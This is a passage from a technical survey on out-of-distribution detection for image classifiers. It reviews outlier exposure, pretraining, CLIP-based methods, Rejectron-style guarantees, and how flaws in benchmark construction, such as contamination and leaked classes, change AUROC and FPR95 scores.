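The theorems still apply to detectors that use some of this information. An algorithm's design may depend on anything except the actual pair of ID and OOD distributions, so a fixed collection of outlier images, a pretrained network and a dictionary all count as part of the design. A detector that uses them still fails on some pair in the domain space. Class names, images or unlabelled inputs from the actual OOD source take a detector outside the theorems, because they give the algorithm evidence about the actual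 pair.

Two studies tested several kinds of information on the same near-OOD task, with CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added outliers to the training set. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tried pretraining, class names and a few labelled OOD images.

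| Information supplied | AUROC (%) | What it reveals about the test classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 training set only | 75.4 | Nothing |
| The same, plus web images as outliers | 75.7 | Perhaps similar images |
| The same, plus pretraining of a ResNet | 81.7 | Probably similar images |
| The same, plus pretraining of a vision transformer | 95.5 | Probably similar images |
| Image–text model and the 100 ID class names | 69.5 | Perhaps similar images with captions |
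| The same model, plus the 10 OOD class names | 94.7 | Their names |
| Pretrained transformer, plus one labelled image per OOD class | 98.7 | Ten example images |

The networks and scores also differ between rows, so the gaps do not measure the value of the information alone.

### Outliers in training

Outlier exposure teaches a classifier to be unsure about a large set of images outside its classes. In addition to the usual loss on ID images, training minimises

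$$w \cdot \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \log p(c \mid x')\right],$$

where the weight $w$ was 0.5 for images. With two classes, an outlier that gets probabilities of 99% and 1% adds a loss of 2.3 before weighting, and one that gets 50% for each class adds the minimum, 0.69. The detector score is still the maximum softmax probability.

For the CIFAR classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web photographs, after removing every image that also appears in the CIFAR datasets. For Places365, a scene dataset, they used a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. The table gives AUROC in percent before and after exposure.

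| ID data | OOD test data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Average of eight sets | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Average of eight sets | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| Places365 | Average of eight sets | 66.5 | 90.6 |
| Places365 | 69 other scene categories | 61.5 | 63.1 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Icons and emojis | 96.4 | 99.8 |

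Three of the eight test sets for each CIFAR classifier contain artificial noise or blobs. Without them, the average gain for CIFAR-100 falls from 14.8 to 10.4 percentage points. Exposure barely helped on two of the near-OOD pairs, although it helped noticeably when CIFAR-10 was the ID dataset.

The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. About 50,000 images from the web collection worked nearly as well as the full collection, but using CIFAR-10 as the outlier set hardly improved a CIFAR-100 classifier. Noisy copies of ID images did not help because the network quickly memorised the noise pattern. Images from a generative network raised the average AUROC for CIFAR-10 only from 88.1% to 89.6%, while real outliers raised it to 97.2%.

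Outliers also help density models, which can assign higher likelihoods to OOD images than to ID images. Hendrycks and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned it to give outliers a lower likelihood than ID images. Its AUROC for detecting images of house numbers rose from 15.8% to 75.8%. The outliers serve as the background density in a likelihood ratio, a density that ID data alone cannot supply.

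The benefit depends on how well the outliers cover the new OOD source. Suppose the share of the new source in any region of input space is at most $\Lambda$ times the share of the outliers there. A detector that accepts a share $r$ of the outliers then accepts at most a share $\Lambda r$ of the new inputs. If the outliers come equally from 1,000 kinds of object and the new source is spread evenly over 100 of those kinds, $\Lambda$ is 10, so a detector that accepts 1% of the outliers accepts at most 10% of the new inputs. If the new source produces only one kind, the bound is useless, because the accepted 1% of outliers could consist of ten entire kinds, including that one.

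The test images in these experiments were new to the network, but it may have seen other images of the same classes during training. Removing the CIFAR images from a web collection leaves other photographs of the same kinds of object, perhaps including some of the ID classes. The experiment with house numbers is less open to this problem, because its outliers were natural photographs and the classifier still became better at flagging emojis.

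Li and colleagues later found a drawback when they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outliers. Training with outliers improved detection on most test sets with new classes, though not on handwritten digits. But it lowered classification accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes whose appearance had changed. A network that learns to be unsure about a wide range of inputs can also become unsure about altered images of classes it knows, such as a blurred photo of a dog.

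They also tested a classifier with an extra output for "anything else". Its known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and its outliers were cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, since they resemble cups, but could not reliably do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### Pretraining on broad data

Fort and colleagues took a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet-21k, which has more than 20,000 classes, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution data, the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 95.5%, or 96.2% with a slightly different transformer. The best earlier result was about 85%. The researchers scored roughly 96% when they tried the task themselves, though they do not claim this is the best a person can do.

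The transformer's architecture, or the way it learned from ImageNet-21k, must have contributed to this result along with the broad data. A ResNet-50 with the same pretraining reached an AUROC of only 81.7%. A larger ResNet reached 90.1%, even though it classified CIFAR-100 slightly more accurately than the transformer (91.6% against 91.0%).

Labels in the pretraining data also helped. A transformer pretrained without labels had an AUROC of 88.8%, while one pretrained with them reached 93.1%, even after Fort and colleagues stopped its fine-tuning early so that the two networks had matching accuracy.

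CIFAR-10 was unseen in this experiment in the sense that fine-tuning used none of its images. But ImageNet-21k covers many everyday animals and vehicles, so the network had probably already learned to tell cars and trucks from the classes of CIFAR-100. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), Krumpl and colleagues warned that such familiarity can inflate results. One example they gave is ImageNet-OOD, a test set drawn from ImageNet-21k itself. Some benchmarks aim to exclude this overlap.

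A test on bacterial DNA gives better evidence that pretraining can help detect classes absent from the pretraining data. The ID data were sequences from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the OOD test data came from 60 classes discovered after 2016. Fort and colleagues pretrained a transformer to fill in hidden letters of DNA sequences, using the ID data and unlabelled validation data that included bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016. After fine-tuning, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 77.5%, compared with 64.8% for a convolutional network without pretraining, though part of the gain may come from the change of architecture.

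By 2025, Li and colleagues had compared twelve models, including a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. On ImageNet-OOD, the separation between ID and OOD features improved very slowly with model size. At every size, the best of six common scores did worse than the linear oracle described earlier. Pretrained features can therefore contain the necessary information without it being clear which part a detector should use.

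### Class names and lists of words

CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, converts both images and phrases into vectors. To classify a photograph, it picks the class name whose vector is most similar to the photograph's. An engineer can therefore build a classifier without collecting any training images, and the class names define which inputs count as in-distribution.

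Class names can determine whether an input is OOD when the training samples do not. In the earlier example, the photograph of a forty-first dog breed is ID if the class is named "dog" and OOD if the classes are named after the other forty breeds.

Given only the names of the ID classes, CLIP reached an AUROC of only 69.5% at distinguishing CIFAR-100 (ID) from CIFAR-10 (OOD). Fort and colleagues then added the ten OOD class names as possible answers and used the total probability of the ID names as the score, which raised the AUROC to 94.7%. When the OOD images were house numbers, adding the single word "number" raised it from 93.1% to 99.7%. The model received no new images in either case, but the added words described the test set, so the OOD classes were known in advance.

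A method called NegLabel avoids this by using a long list of words that differ from the ID names. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give its score as

$$S(x) = \frac{\text{sim}(x, \mathcal{Y})}{\text{sim}(x, \mathcal{Y}) + \text{sim}(x, \mathcal{Y}^{-})},$$

where $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of ID names, $\mathcal{Y}^{-}$ is the set of other words, known as negative labels, and sim adds up the similarities between the image and the words in a set. If a photograph of a fox has a total similarity of 5 to the ID names and 15 to the negative labels, its score is 0.25. The negative labels come from WordNet, a large database of English words, and the experiments used about 11,000 of them.

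Li, Jiang and colleagues extended this method with synthetic images. Their system, SynOOD, first uses a language model to list the background items in an ID photograph, such as the bamboo around a panda. An image generator then gradually replaces the panda with those items, guided by the energy score of an ordinary classifier. SynOOD fine-tunes part of CLIP and about half of the negative labels on these images.

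The table gives AUROC in percent with ImageNet-1K as ID data. The first column of results averages scores over four datasets, which cover plants and animals, scenes, and textures. The other two columns use the near-OOD and far-OOD groups of the OpenOOD suite.

| Detector | Information about classes | Four sets | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, transformer trained on ImageNet | ID images and labels | 91.5 | – | – |
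| ASH, network trained with AugMix | ID images and labels | – | 82.2 | 96.1 |
| CLIP with maximum softmax (MCM) | ID names | 90.8 | 59.9 | 80.7 |
| NegLabel | ID names and negative labels | 94.2 | 75.5 | 94.3 |
| SynOOD | The same, plus 50,000 ID and 50,000 synthetic images | 97.0 | 77.6 | 96.2 |

Negative labels improve CLIP considerably, but on near-OOD data all three CLIP methods do worse than a classifier trained on the full ImageNet-1K training set. This comparison is rough because the networks differ and the near-OOD group for the CLIP methods may also include ImageNet-O. SynOOD's gain over NegLabel on the four sets came almost entirely from Places and textures, where it exceeded 5 points, compared with less than half a point on the other two.

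NegLabel does not require knowing the test classes, but its 11,000 words probably name or closely describe many of them. CLIP's training data may also contain similar photographs. These detectors are therefore most useful for objects that are new to the classifier but familiar to people who write captions. An unfamiliar object that matches none of the words could still get a high score.

### Tuning on OOD images

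Detectors have settings such as a temperature, a clipping level or the number of feature directions to keep. Engineers can use OOD images to choose these settings. In the tests described earlier, doing so added 1.7 points of AUROC for FOLD and, in the work of Li and colleagues, more than 10 points on average for the Mahalanobis score.

Choosing settings separately for each test set can produce an average that no single setting achieves. Suppose one setting gives an AUROC of 90% on textures and 70% on scenes, while another gives the reverse. Choosing the better setting for each set gives an average of 90%. A detector in use needs one setting fixed before the inputs arrive, and either choice averages 80%.

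Some early methods tuned their settings, or even retrained their networks, for each OOD source. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that such results are not comparable with those of a detector that has to handle all sources. They made their own validation data by altering ID images, for example by averaging two photographs or by cutting one into 16 pieces and shuffling them. The DNA benchmark separates its validation and test classes by date of discovery, and Krumpl and colleagues set aside six classes with 10,000 images for validation. This separation keeps the test classes new, but settings tuned on the validation classes may not suit them.

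A few labelled examples of the test classes can improve detection more than adjusting any setting. Fort and colleagues trained a small classifier on the features of a pretrained transformer, with outputs for all 100 ID classes and all ten OOD classes. With one image per OOD class, the AUROC rose from 96.2% to 98.7%, and with ten it reached 99.5%. This is useful for a team that collects outliers found in deployment and retrains regularly. But this is ordinary classification with very few examples, so the result does not indicate how the detector would handle an OOD class that was not in its training data.

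### Learning from the test inputs without labels

Unlabelled inputs from deployment also contain information about the OOD source. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee for a learner that can examine these inputs before answering and abstain on some of them.

The learner receives $n$ labelled training examples from a distribution $P$ and $n$ unlabelled test inputs from a distribution $Q$, which may be completely different. The correct labels, 0 or 1, follow an unknown rule $f$ in a known set $C$ with VC dimension $d$. The learner returns a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs on which it is willing to answer. Its performance has two parts:

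$$\text{err}_Q = P_{x \sim Q}\big(x \in S \text{ and } h(x) \ne f(x)\big), \qquad \text{rej}_P = P_{x \sim P}(x \notin S).$$

OOD detection fits this setting if $f$ is 0 for ID inputs and 1 for OOD inputs, so that all the training labels are 0. If $h$ outputs 0 everywhere, $\text{rej}_P$ is the false-alarm rate, and $\text{err}_Q$ is the share of all test inputs that are OOD and are not rejected.

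The algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. Find a rule $h$ in $C$ that makes no errors on the training examples.
2. Look for another rule $c$ in $C$ that agrees with $h$ on every training example but, among the test inputs not yet rejected, disagrees with it on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the whole test set.
3. If there is such a rule, reject every input on which $c$ and $h$ disagree, and repeat step 2. If there is none, stop.

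Access to the test inputs helps in the domains with a narrow gap, where every OOD input is the same point $y$ inside the gap. Let $C$ contain the rules that output 1 on one interval and 0 elsewhere. If half of the test inputs are copies of $y$, a rule that outputs 1 only close to $y$ matches $h$ on the training set and differs from it on half of the test set. Rejectron therefore rejects the area around $y$. Without the test inputs, nothing would distinguish this gap from the many other spaces between training points.

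Errors on the test set stay low because the true rule $f$ is a candidate for $c$. Since $f$ agrees with $h$ on all the training examples, the search continues as long as more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test inputs are both accepted by Rejectron and misclassified by $h$. False alarms stay low because Rejectron never rejects a training example. It stops after at most $1/\epsilon$ rounds, which limits the complexity of the rejected region, and a region of limited complexity that contains no training examples is unlikely to contain many new inputs from $P$.

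With the recommended $\epsilon$, the theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{err}_Q \le 2\epsilon^* \quad\text{and}\quad \text{rej}_P \le \epsilon^*, \qquad \epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

The interval rules have $d = 2$. With 100,000 training examples, 100,000 test inputs and $\delta = 5\%$, the false-alarm rate is at most 4.5%, and undetected OOD inputs make up at most 8.9% of the test data. The 8.9% bound is weak if OOD inputs are rare. When only 1% of test inputs are OOD, a detector that accepts everything also satisfies it.

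Richer rules need far more data. Rules with a VC dimension of one million need about 20 billion examples of each kind to bring $\epsilon^*$ down to 10%. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that the dependence on $\sqrt{d/n}$ is unavoidable, up to constant and logarithmic factors, so halving the guaranteed error takes roughly four times as much data.

Rejectron also assumes a procedure that can find the rule in $C$ with the fewest errors on any labelled dataset. Step 2 gives this procedure $n+1$ copies of each training example with the label from $h$, and one copy of each remaining test input with the opposite of $h$'s label. For $n = 1{,}000$ that is about a million examples. Disagreeing with $h$ on even one training example adds $n+1$ errors, more than disagreeing on every test input could remove, so the best rule disagrees only on test inputs. Finding the best rule can take impractically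 long even for simple sets of rules, and ordinary neural network training is not guaranteed to find it.

A version of the theorem still holds if an adversary chooses the test inputs after inspecting $h$. In the short theorem about a fixed detector, a source could defeat the detector by repeatedly sending the same misjudged airplane. Here the learner chooses $S$ only after seeing the test inputs, so it can detect the repetition. The system must therefore wait for a batch or revisit earlier answers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, for instance, that an operator could run the method daily and send the rejected images for inspection.

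### Accepting or refusing a whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, look for guarantees that do not need such a demanding procedure. Their learner also receives labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs. It either returns a classifier or refuses the test distribution as a whole, under two conditions:

- If it returns a classifier, that classifier has a low error on the test distribution, with high probability.
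- If the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it returns a classifier, with high probability.

The learner may refuse after any other change, including a harmless one. This freedom lets the guarantee cover arbitrary test distributions.

One of their algorithms compares moments, which are averages of products of features. It makes no predictions if the moments of the test inputs differ from those of the training distribution, and otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels. The guarantee covers any labelling rule that lies between two polynomials whose average squared difference is small on the training distribution. That squared difference is a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, the polynomials are also close together on the test data, so the rule between them cannot behave very differently there.

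The number of moments grows quickly. With 100 features, there are 5,050 averages of products of two features and about 4.4 million of products of four. Klivans and colleagues found faster methods for rules that divide the space with a single flat boundary. These methods estimate the boundary so precisely that its position is uncertain only within a thin region, then check that few test inputs fall there. The researchers also proved that for some other sets of rules, such as convex sets, any learner of this kind needs time exponential in the number of features.

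These results require training inputs to follow a known, simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, and photographs do not. Their guarantees also concern the accuracy of labels, and an input from a new class has no correct label among the known ones. When no permitted rule labels both the training and test sets correctly, the guaranteed bound on error grows with the smallest sum of training and test errors that any permitted rule can achieve. If 30% of test inputs are airplanes and the only labels are "cat" and "dog", that sum is at least 30%, so the learner may accept the test set without violating its guarantee.

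### Unlabelled mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar data

A deployed system usually collects a mixture of ID and OOD inputs. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for such data called SAL ("separate and learn"). SAL first picks out likely outliers from the mixture, then trains a detector to distinguish them from the labelled ID data. The theory, as presented in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), bounds the errors of the separation step and uses these bounds to derive a guarantee for the final detector.

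A short calculation shows why even an unsorted mixture is informative. If a share $\pi$ of the mixture is OOD, the ratio of its density to the ID density is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + \pi\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = (1-\pi) + \pi\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}.$$

This ratio rises with $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$, so it ranks inputs in the best possible order for detecting this OOD source. A classifier trained to tell the mixture from pure ID data can estimate the ratio without labels showing which inputs in the mixture are OOD. With $\pi = 10\%$, the ratio is 0.9 where there are only ID inputs and 1.1 where OOD inputs are twice as dense as ID inputs. This difference is small, so the learner may need a lot of data when OOD inputs are rare. It also learns only about the OOD inputs in the mixture, and later sources may look different.

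### Why these guarantees are compatible with the impossibility theorems

The impossibility proof for narrow gaps relies on the learner returning the same rule whether or not there is a gap. Unlabelled test inputs invalidate this step, because the batch contains many copies of a point in only one of the two cases.

The guarantees also depend on restrictions that the impossibility theorems do not assume. In the example of a million randomly divided points, if test inputs come equally from both groups, every point is equally likely to appear in the test batch, so the batch contains no information about the division. The theorem for Rejectron does not help here, because a set of rules that includes every division has a VC dimension of one million. No amount of unlabelled data can separate two identical distributions either. Goldwasser and colleagues exclude that case by assuming that each input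 has one correct label.

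## How the construction of benchmarks changes the scores

The images in a test set can raise or lower a detector's score for reasons unrelated to recognising new classes. If all the OOD images are sketches and all the ID images are photographs, a detector can separate them by style alone. If some images labelled OOD show an ID class, a detector that correctly accepts them gets a worse score. Only flaws that raise scores can support the claim that detectors succeed because benchmarks are easy. The usual test sets for ImageNet-1K have flaws of both kinds.

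### Differences in source and style

Most benchmarks take their ID and OOD images from separate collections, which may differ in image quality and framing as well as in their classes. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built a test set that reduces the differences in quality and framing. Its ID images come from ImageNet-1K and its OOD images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes ImageNet-1K, so both were collected through the same process.

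ImageNet-OOD excludes classes that are broader or narrower versions of an ID class. Frozen desserts are excluded, for example, because pictures of them often show ice cream, an ID class. It also excludes all living things, because the hierarchy of class names is unreliable for them. The class "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but the hierarchy does not connect the two. A final inspection by hand removed classes that people confuse with ID classes, such as violas, which look like violins. This left 31,807 images from 637 classes.

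The table compares this result with the one on OpenImage-O, a set that human labellers selected from a different photo collection. Scores are AUROC in percent, averaged over 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K.

| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.6 | 79.8 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 |
| MaxLogit | 87.9 | 80.5 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 |
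| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.0 | 64.8 |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 76.0 | 59.3 |

On OpenImage-O, ASH beats the 2016 baseline, maximum softmax probability, by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH is 0.3 points worse than the baseline, and the largest gain by any detector is 0.9 points, for Max-Cosine. (Yang and colleagues give the largest gain as 0.7 points, the figure for MaxLogit.) Nearly all the progress since the baseline therefore disappears on ImageNet-OOD.

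The baseline, which is the simplest detector, loses much less. It exceeds the chance level of 50% by 34.6 points on OpenImage-O and 29.8 points on ImageNet-OOD. Differences in source may explain much of the newer detectors' advantage, but they explain little of the baseline's success. The two test sets also contain different classes, so style may not account for the whole change. ImageNet-OOD excludes living things, which could even make it easier than a set that includes unfamiliar kinds of birds or dogs.

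Other tests by Yang and colleagues show more directly that detectors respond to style. One test used sketches of ImageNet-1K classes as the ID images and the photographs in ImageNet-OOD as the OOD images. The AUROC was 46.4% for the maximum softmax probability, 39.9% for energy and 26.3% for the nearest-neighbour score. All three tended to rate a sketch of a known object as more unfamiliar than a photograph of an unknown one.

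Another experiment applied detectors to networks with random weights. An untrained network has not learned any classes, so any separation between ID and OOD images must come from simpler properties of the images. These detectors tended to label blurred images as OOD and noisy ones as ID. On ImageNet-OOD they scored close to 50%, which suggests that few of these simpler properties separate its images from ID ones.

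Even MaxLogit's small remaining gain has little to do with detecting new classes. MaxLogit ranked ImageNet-OOD images almost exactly as the maximum softmax probability did, and its advantage came from giving higher scores to ID images that the classifier had labelled wrongly. If a detector should also catch those mistakes, the maximum softmax probability is better, with an AUROC of 86.9% against 84.1% for MaxLogit.

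### Measuring how different an image is

For some images, the division into ID and OOD is arbitrary. For example, a benchmark may count "African elephant" as an ID class and "African bush elephant" as an OOD class. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare this with the sorites paradox, in which a heap loses one grain at a time and no single grain marks the point where it stops being a heap. They therefore measure how much each image differs from the ID data instead of labeling it ID or OOD.

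Their method divides each CLIP feature vector into one half for content and one for style. They learned the division from phrases, such as descriptions of the same object in two styles or of two objects in the same style. Because CLIP places images and texts in a shared space, they can apply the same division to images. An image's semantic shift is the distance from its content half to the tenth-nearest content half among ImageNet-1K images. Its covariate shift is the same distance measured between style halves.

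The division separates content from style fairly well. CLIP classified 67.5% of ImageNet-1K test images correctly from the content half alone, compared with 70.1% from the full vector. It classified 7.3% correctly from the style half, so that half still contains a little information about the classes.

Long and colleagues sorted about 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images into eight levels of each kind of shift and tested eight detectors on a ResNet-50. They also generated 320,000 images in 51 styles, such as watercolour and papercut. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in percentage points, for each step up in level.

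| Detector | Semantic shift, ImageNet-21K | Covariate shift, ImageNet-21K | Semantic shift, generated images | Covariate shift, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | +5.6 | −2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |
| k-th nearest neighbour | +6.6 | −2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| ASH | +5.6 | −1.7 | +3.5 | +0.8 |
| GradNorm | +1.3 | −0.6 | +2.9 | −0.7 |

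For most detectors, the AUROC on ImageNet-21K rose by nearly 40 points between the lowest and highest levels of semantic shift. A benchmark's designer can therefore get a poor or an excellent score from the same detector by choosing how much semantic shift the OOD images have.

The size of the style change may explain why these results seem to conflict with the finding that detectors respond more to style than to new classes. Most of ImageNet-21K resembles ImageNet-1K in style. A modest change in style there may only make an object harder to recognise, which can hide that its class is new. A drastic change can make the image itself look unfamiliar, as it did with the sketches and as the generated images suggest.

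The scale is an imperfect measure of difficulty. CLIP determines the levels, so the result partly shows that images far apart for one network are easy for another to separate. The lowest levels also contain many images that arguably show ID classes. The maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 68.0% on all of ImageNet-21K and 79.5% on images with larger semantic shifts. The comparison does not show how much of this gain comes from easier images and how much comes from fewer labelling errors.

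### Known objects in images labelled OOD

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked for such errors by hand. They looked for objects from any of the 1,000 ID classes in 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K. In Places and Species, two of the most widely used sets, more than half of the images they could judge contained such an object.

Some of this ID contamination comes from overlapping class names. Places includes "hayfield" as an OOD class, although "hay" is an ID class. Other cases are accidental, as when a picture of the sky includes an airplane or a picture of a striped texture shows a zebra.

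Suppose that a share $p$ of the test images show ID objects. If a detector accepts a share $a$ of these images and a share $f$ of the images that are truly OOD, its measured FPR95 is

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,f.$$

If a fraction $p$ of the images in an OOD test set are contaminated, meaning that they contain in-distribution objects, a detector that rejected every true OOD image and accepted 95% of the contaminated ones would have a measured FPR95 of $0.95p$. On Places, where $p$ is about 59.5%, this detector would appear to accept about 56.5% of OOD images.

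Rozumnyi and colleagues used EVA02, a large vision transformer, to measure the effect of cleaning the test sets. The table shows the lowest FPR95 among 21 post-hoc detectors on each full test set and on the sample that remained after Bitterwolf and colleagues removed contaminated and unclear images.

| Test set | Images with ID objects | FPR95, full set | FPR95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
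| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| COOD | 38.2% | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 48.2% | 35.7% |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% | 11.9% | 7.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

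The average falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, so almost half of the apparent misses disappear. The cleaned samples contain only 151 to 383 images each, and choosing the best of 21 detectors on so few images makes the results look slightly better than they are.

On the full Places set, the best real detector scores 25.3%, much better than the flawless detector's 56.5%. The real detector must therefore have flagged more than half of the images with ID objects, probably because many of those objects are small or in the background. The benchmark counts these flags as correct. In an example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a vision transformer recognised a pole beside an empty desert road and accepted the image, since "pole" is an ID class. A weaker ResNet-50 recognised nothing and flagged the image, which counted as correct.

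Contamination can hide the advantage of better detectors. For one vision transformer, cleaning the Species sample lowered FPR95 by 25.6 points for the maximum softmax probability and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis score.

Some of the improvement depends on how one defines an OOD image. Bitterwolf and colleagues call an image OOD only if it contains no ID object. Their cleaning would therefore remove the earlier example of a dog beside an unknown machine. If the system should notice the machine, removing that image hides a real failure.

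### The NINCO test set

The same team built a new test set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), by inspecting every image themselves. It has 5,879 images in 64 OOD classes, more than half of them from Species. The team looked for classes that were varied, challenging and clearly outside ImageNet-1K. They did not choose classes at random, because nobody can sample at random from everything a system might encounter.

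The average over these 64 classes hides large differences between them. The best detector overall, the Mahalanobis score on a pretrained vision transformer, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often mistake for sea lions. It also accepted 84% of doughnuts, which networks confuse with bagels, and 73% of chicken quesadillas, which they confuse with burritos.

A similar transformer trained to classify all of ImageNet-21K, which has a class for fur seals, labelled 92% of the fur seals correctly. The images therefore contain enough information to tell the two animals apart, but the detector does not use it.

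Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested simple artificial images, such as plain black, white or grey ones, which a broken or covered camera might produce. A detector failed a test if it accepted more than 10% of the images. The Mahalanobis score, the relative Mahalanobis score and ViM each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. With a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the Mahalanobis score accepted every black image. Test sets of natural photographs leave out these inputs, so they overstate how dependable such detectors are.

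### Known classes in the role of unknown ones

A mistake in the design of a test can distort scores more than a few contaminated images can. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) traced an AUROC of 32.6% on scanned documents, far worse than random scoring, to the use of memos as the OOD class, even though the network had learned that class in training. The detector had also been fitted on ID data that included memos, so it correctly scored them as familiar.

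Balachandran then removed the memos and retrained the network, so that they really were unfamiliar to it. The AUROC rose to 91.1%. The Mahalanobis score improved from 55.5% to 93.7% and the nearest-neighbour score from 63.4% to 92.4%.

When a class in the OOD test set is also in the ID data, the network learns distinctive features for it. A linear classifier given the true labels can then separate it almost perfectly from the other classes, but detectors without those labels do badly because the class is among their ID data. Balachandran's test reports a leak if the linear classifier is nearly perfect and no detector exceeds an AUROC of 65%. It found 18 of 20 leaks he had deliberately introduced and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases.

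He also applied the test to 24 standard pairs of datasets. It flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, a difficult pair with no leak of this kind. The mistake therefore probably does not affect the usual benchmarks that combine separate datasets. A single independent researcher did this work, and many of the 52 trial cases used the same networks, so the cases are not independent of one another.

*Testing the Test* (2026) describes a different problem, which can arise when researchers hold out one class of a dataset as the anomaly and treat the others as normal. If the held-out class overlaps with the normal ones in feature space, scores can collapse or reverse direction, depending on which class they hold out. The work measures the overlap by the average share of an example's $k$ nearest neighbours that belong to another class:

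$$L_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\#\{j \in N_k(i) : y_j \ne y_i\}}{k},$$

where $N_k(i)$ is the set of neighbours of example $i$ and $y_i$ is its class. If three of an image's ten nearest neighbours belong to other classes, the image contributes 0.3 to this average.

This index does not detect the mistake with the memos. When Balachandran applied his own version of it to the 52 cases, its AUROC for telling leaked cases from clean ones was only 52%. A learned class usually forms its own cluster, so few of its neighbours have other labels. Checking a benchmark requires both tests, because a class can be in the ID data without overlapping other classes, or the reverse.

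### OOD images among ImageNet's own errors

The hardest of the new test sets, Fi-ImageNet-1k, comes from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet-1K. An earlier relabeling project had assigned none of the 1,000 class names to 2,597 of them. Rozumnyi and colleagues re-examined these images and built the test set from the ones that belonged to a class outside the 1,000.

Two annotators studied each image with the help of a description from a language model, a reverse image search and examples of the most similar in-distribution (ID) classes. A third joined them when they disagreed. They accepted an image only if they could name its class and found no ID object anywhere in it.

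| Outcome | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OOD, with a known class | 655 | 25.2% |
| Contains an ID class after all | 962 | 37.0% |
| Too unclear to decide | 980 | 37.7% |

This selection method strongly favours difficult images. Each of the 655 had passed a human check when ImageNet was first compiled, so people had already mistaken it for an ID class. A typical unfamiliar photograph would have failed that check. One of the images shows a Denison barb, a fish, labelled "electric ray". Of the 655, 54.7% show a close relative of the class on their original label, such as another breed or species.

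With EVA02, the best of 21 detectors accepts 65.0% of these images at the usual threshold, compared with 16.9% for NINCO and 18.8% for ImageNet-OOD. The margin of error with 655 images is below four percentage points, far too small to explain the difference.

Images in the set that are not close relatives are also difficult. CLIP-style models that used only the names of the ID classes accepted an average of 83.1% of the close relatives and 75.6% of the rest.

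These images also count as OOD under one definition and ID under another. Their true classes are not on the list, which makes them OOD by class, but they come from the same source as the ID test images, so they are ID by distribution. If the 1.2 million training images contain such labeling errors at the same rate, about 16,000 of them show an unlisted class under an ID label, and training would have taught the network to accept some images of this kind.

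The features of current models still contain much of the information needed to detect OOD images. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested NegLabel on eight image–text models with different lists of negative labels. The table gives the average share of OOD images that the models accepted.

| Negative labels | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| 5,000 words from WordNet | 74.6% |
| About 20 close relatives of each ID class, from a language model | 58.6% |
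| The true names of the OOD classes | 13.8% |

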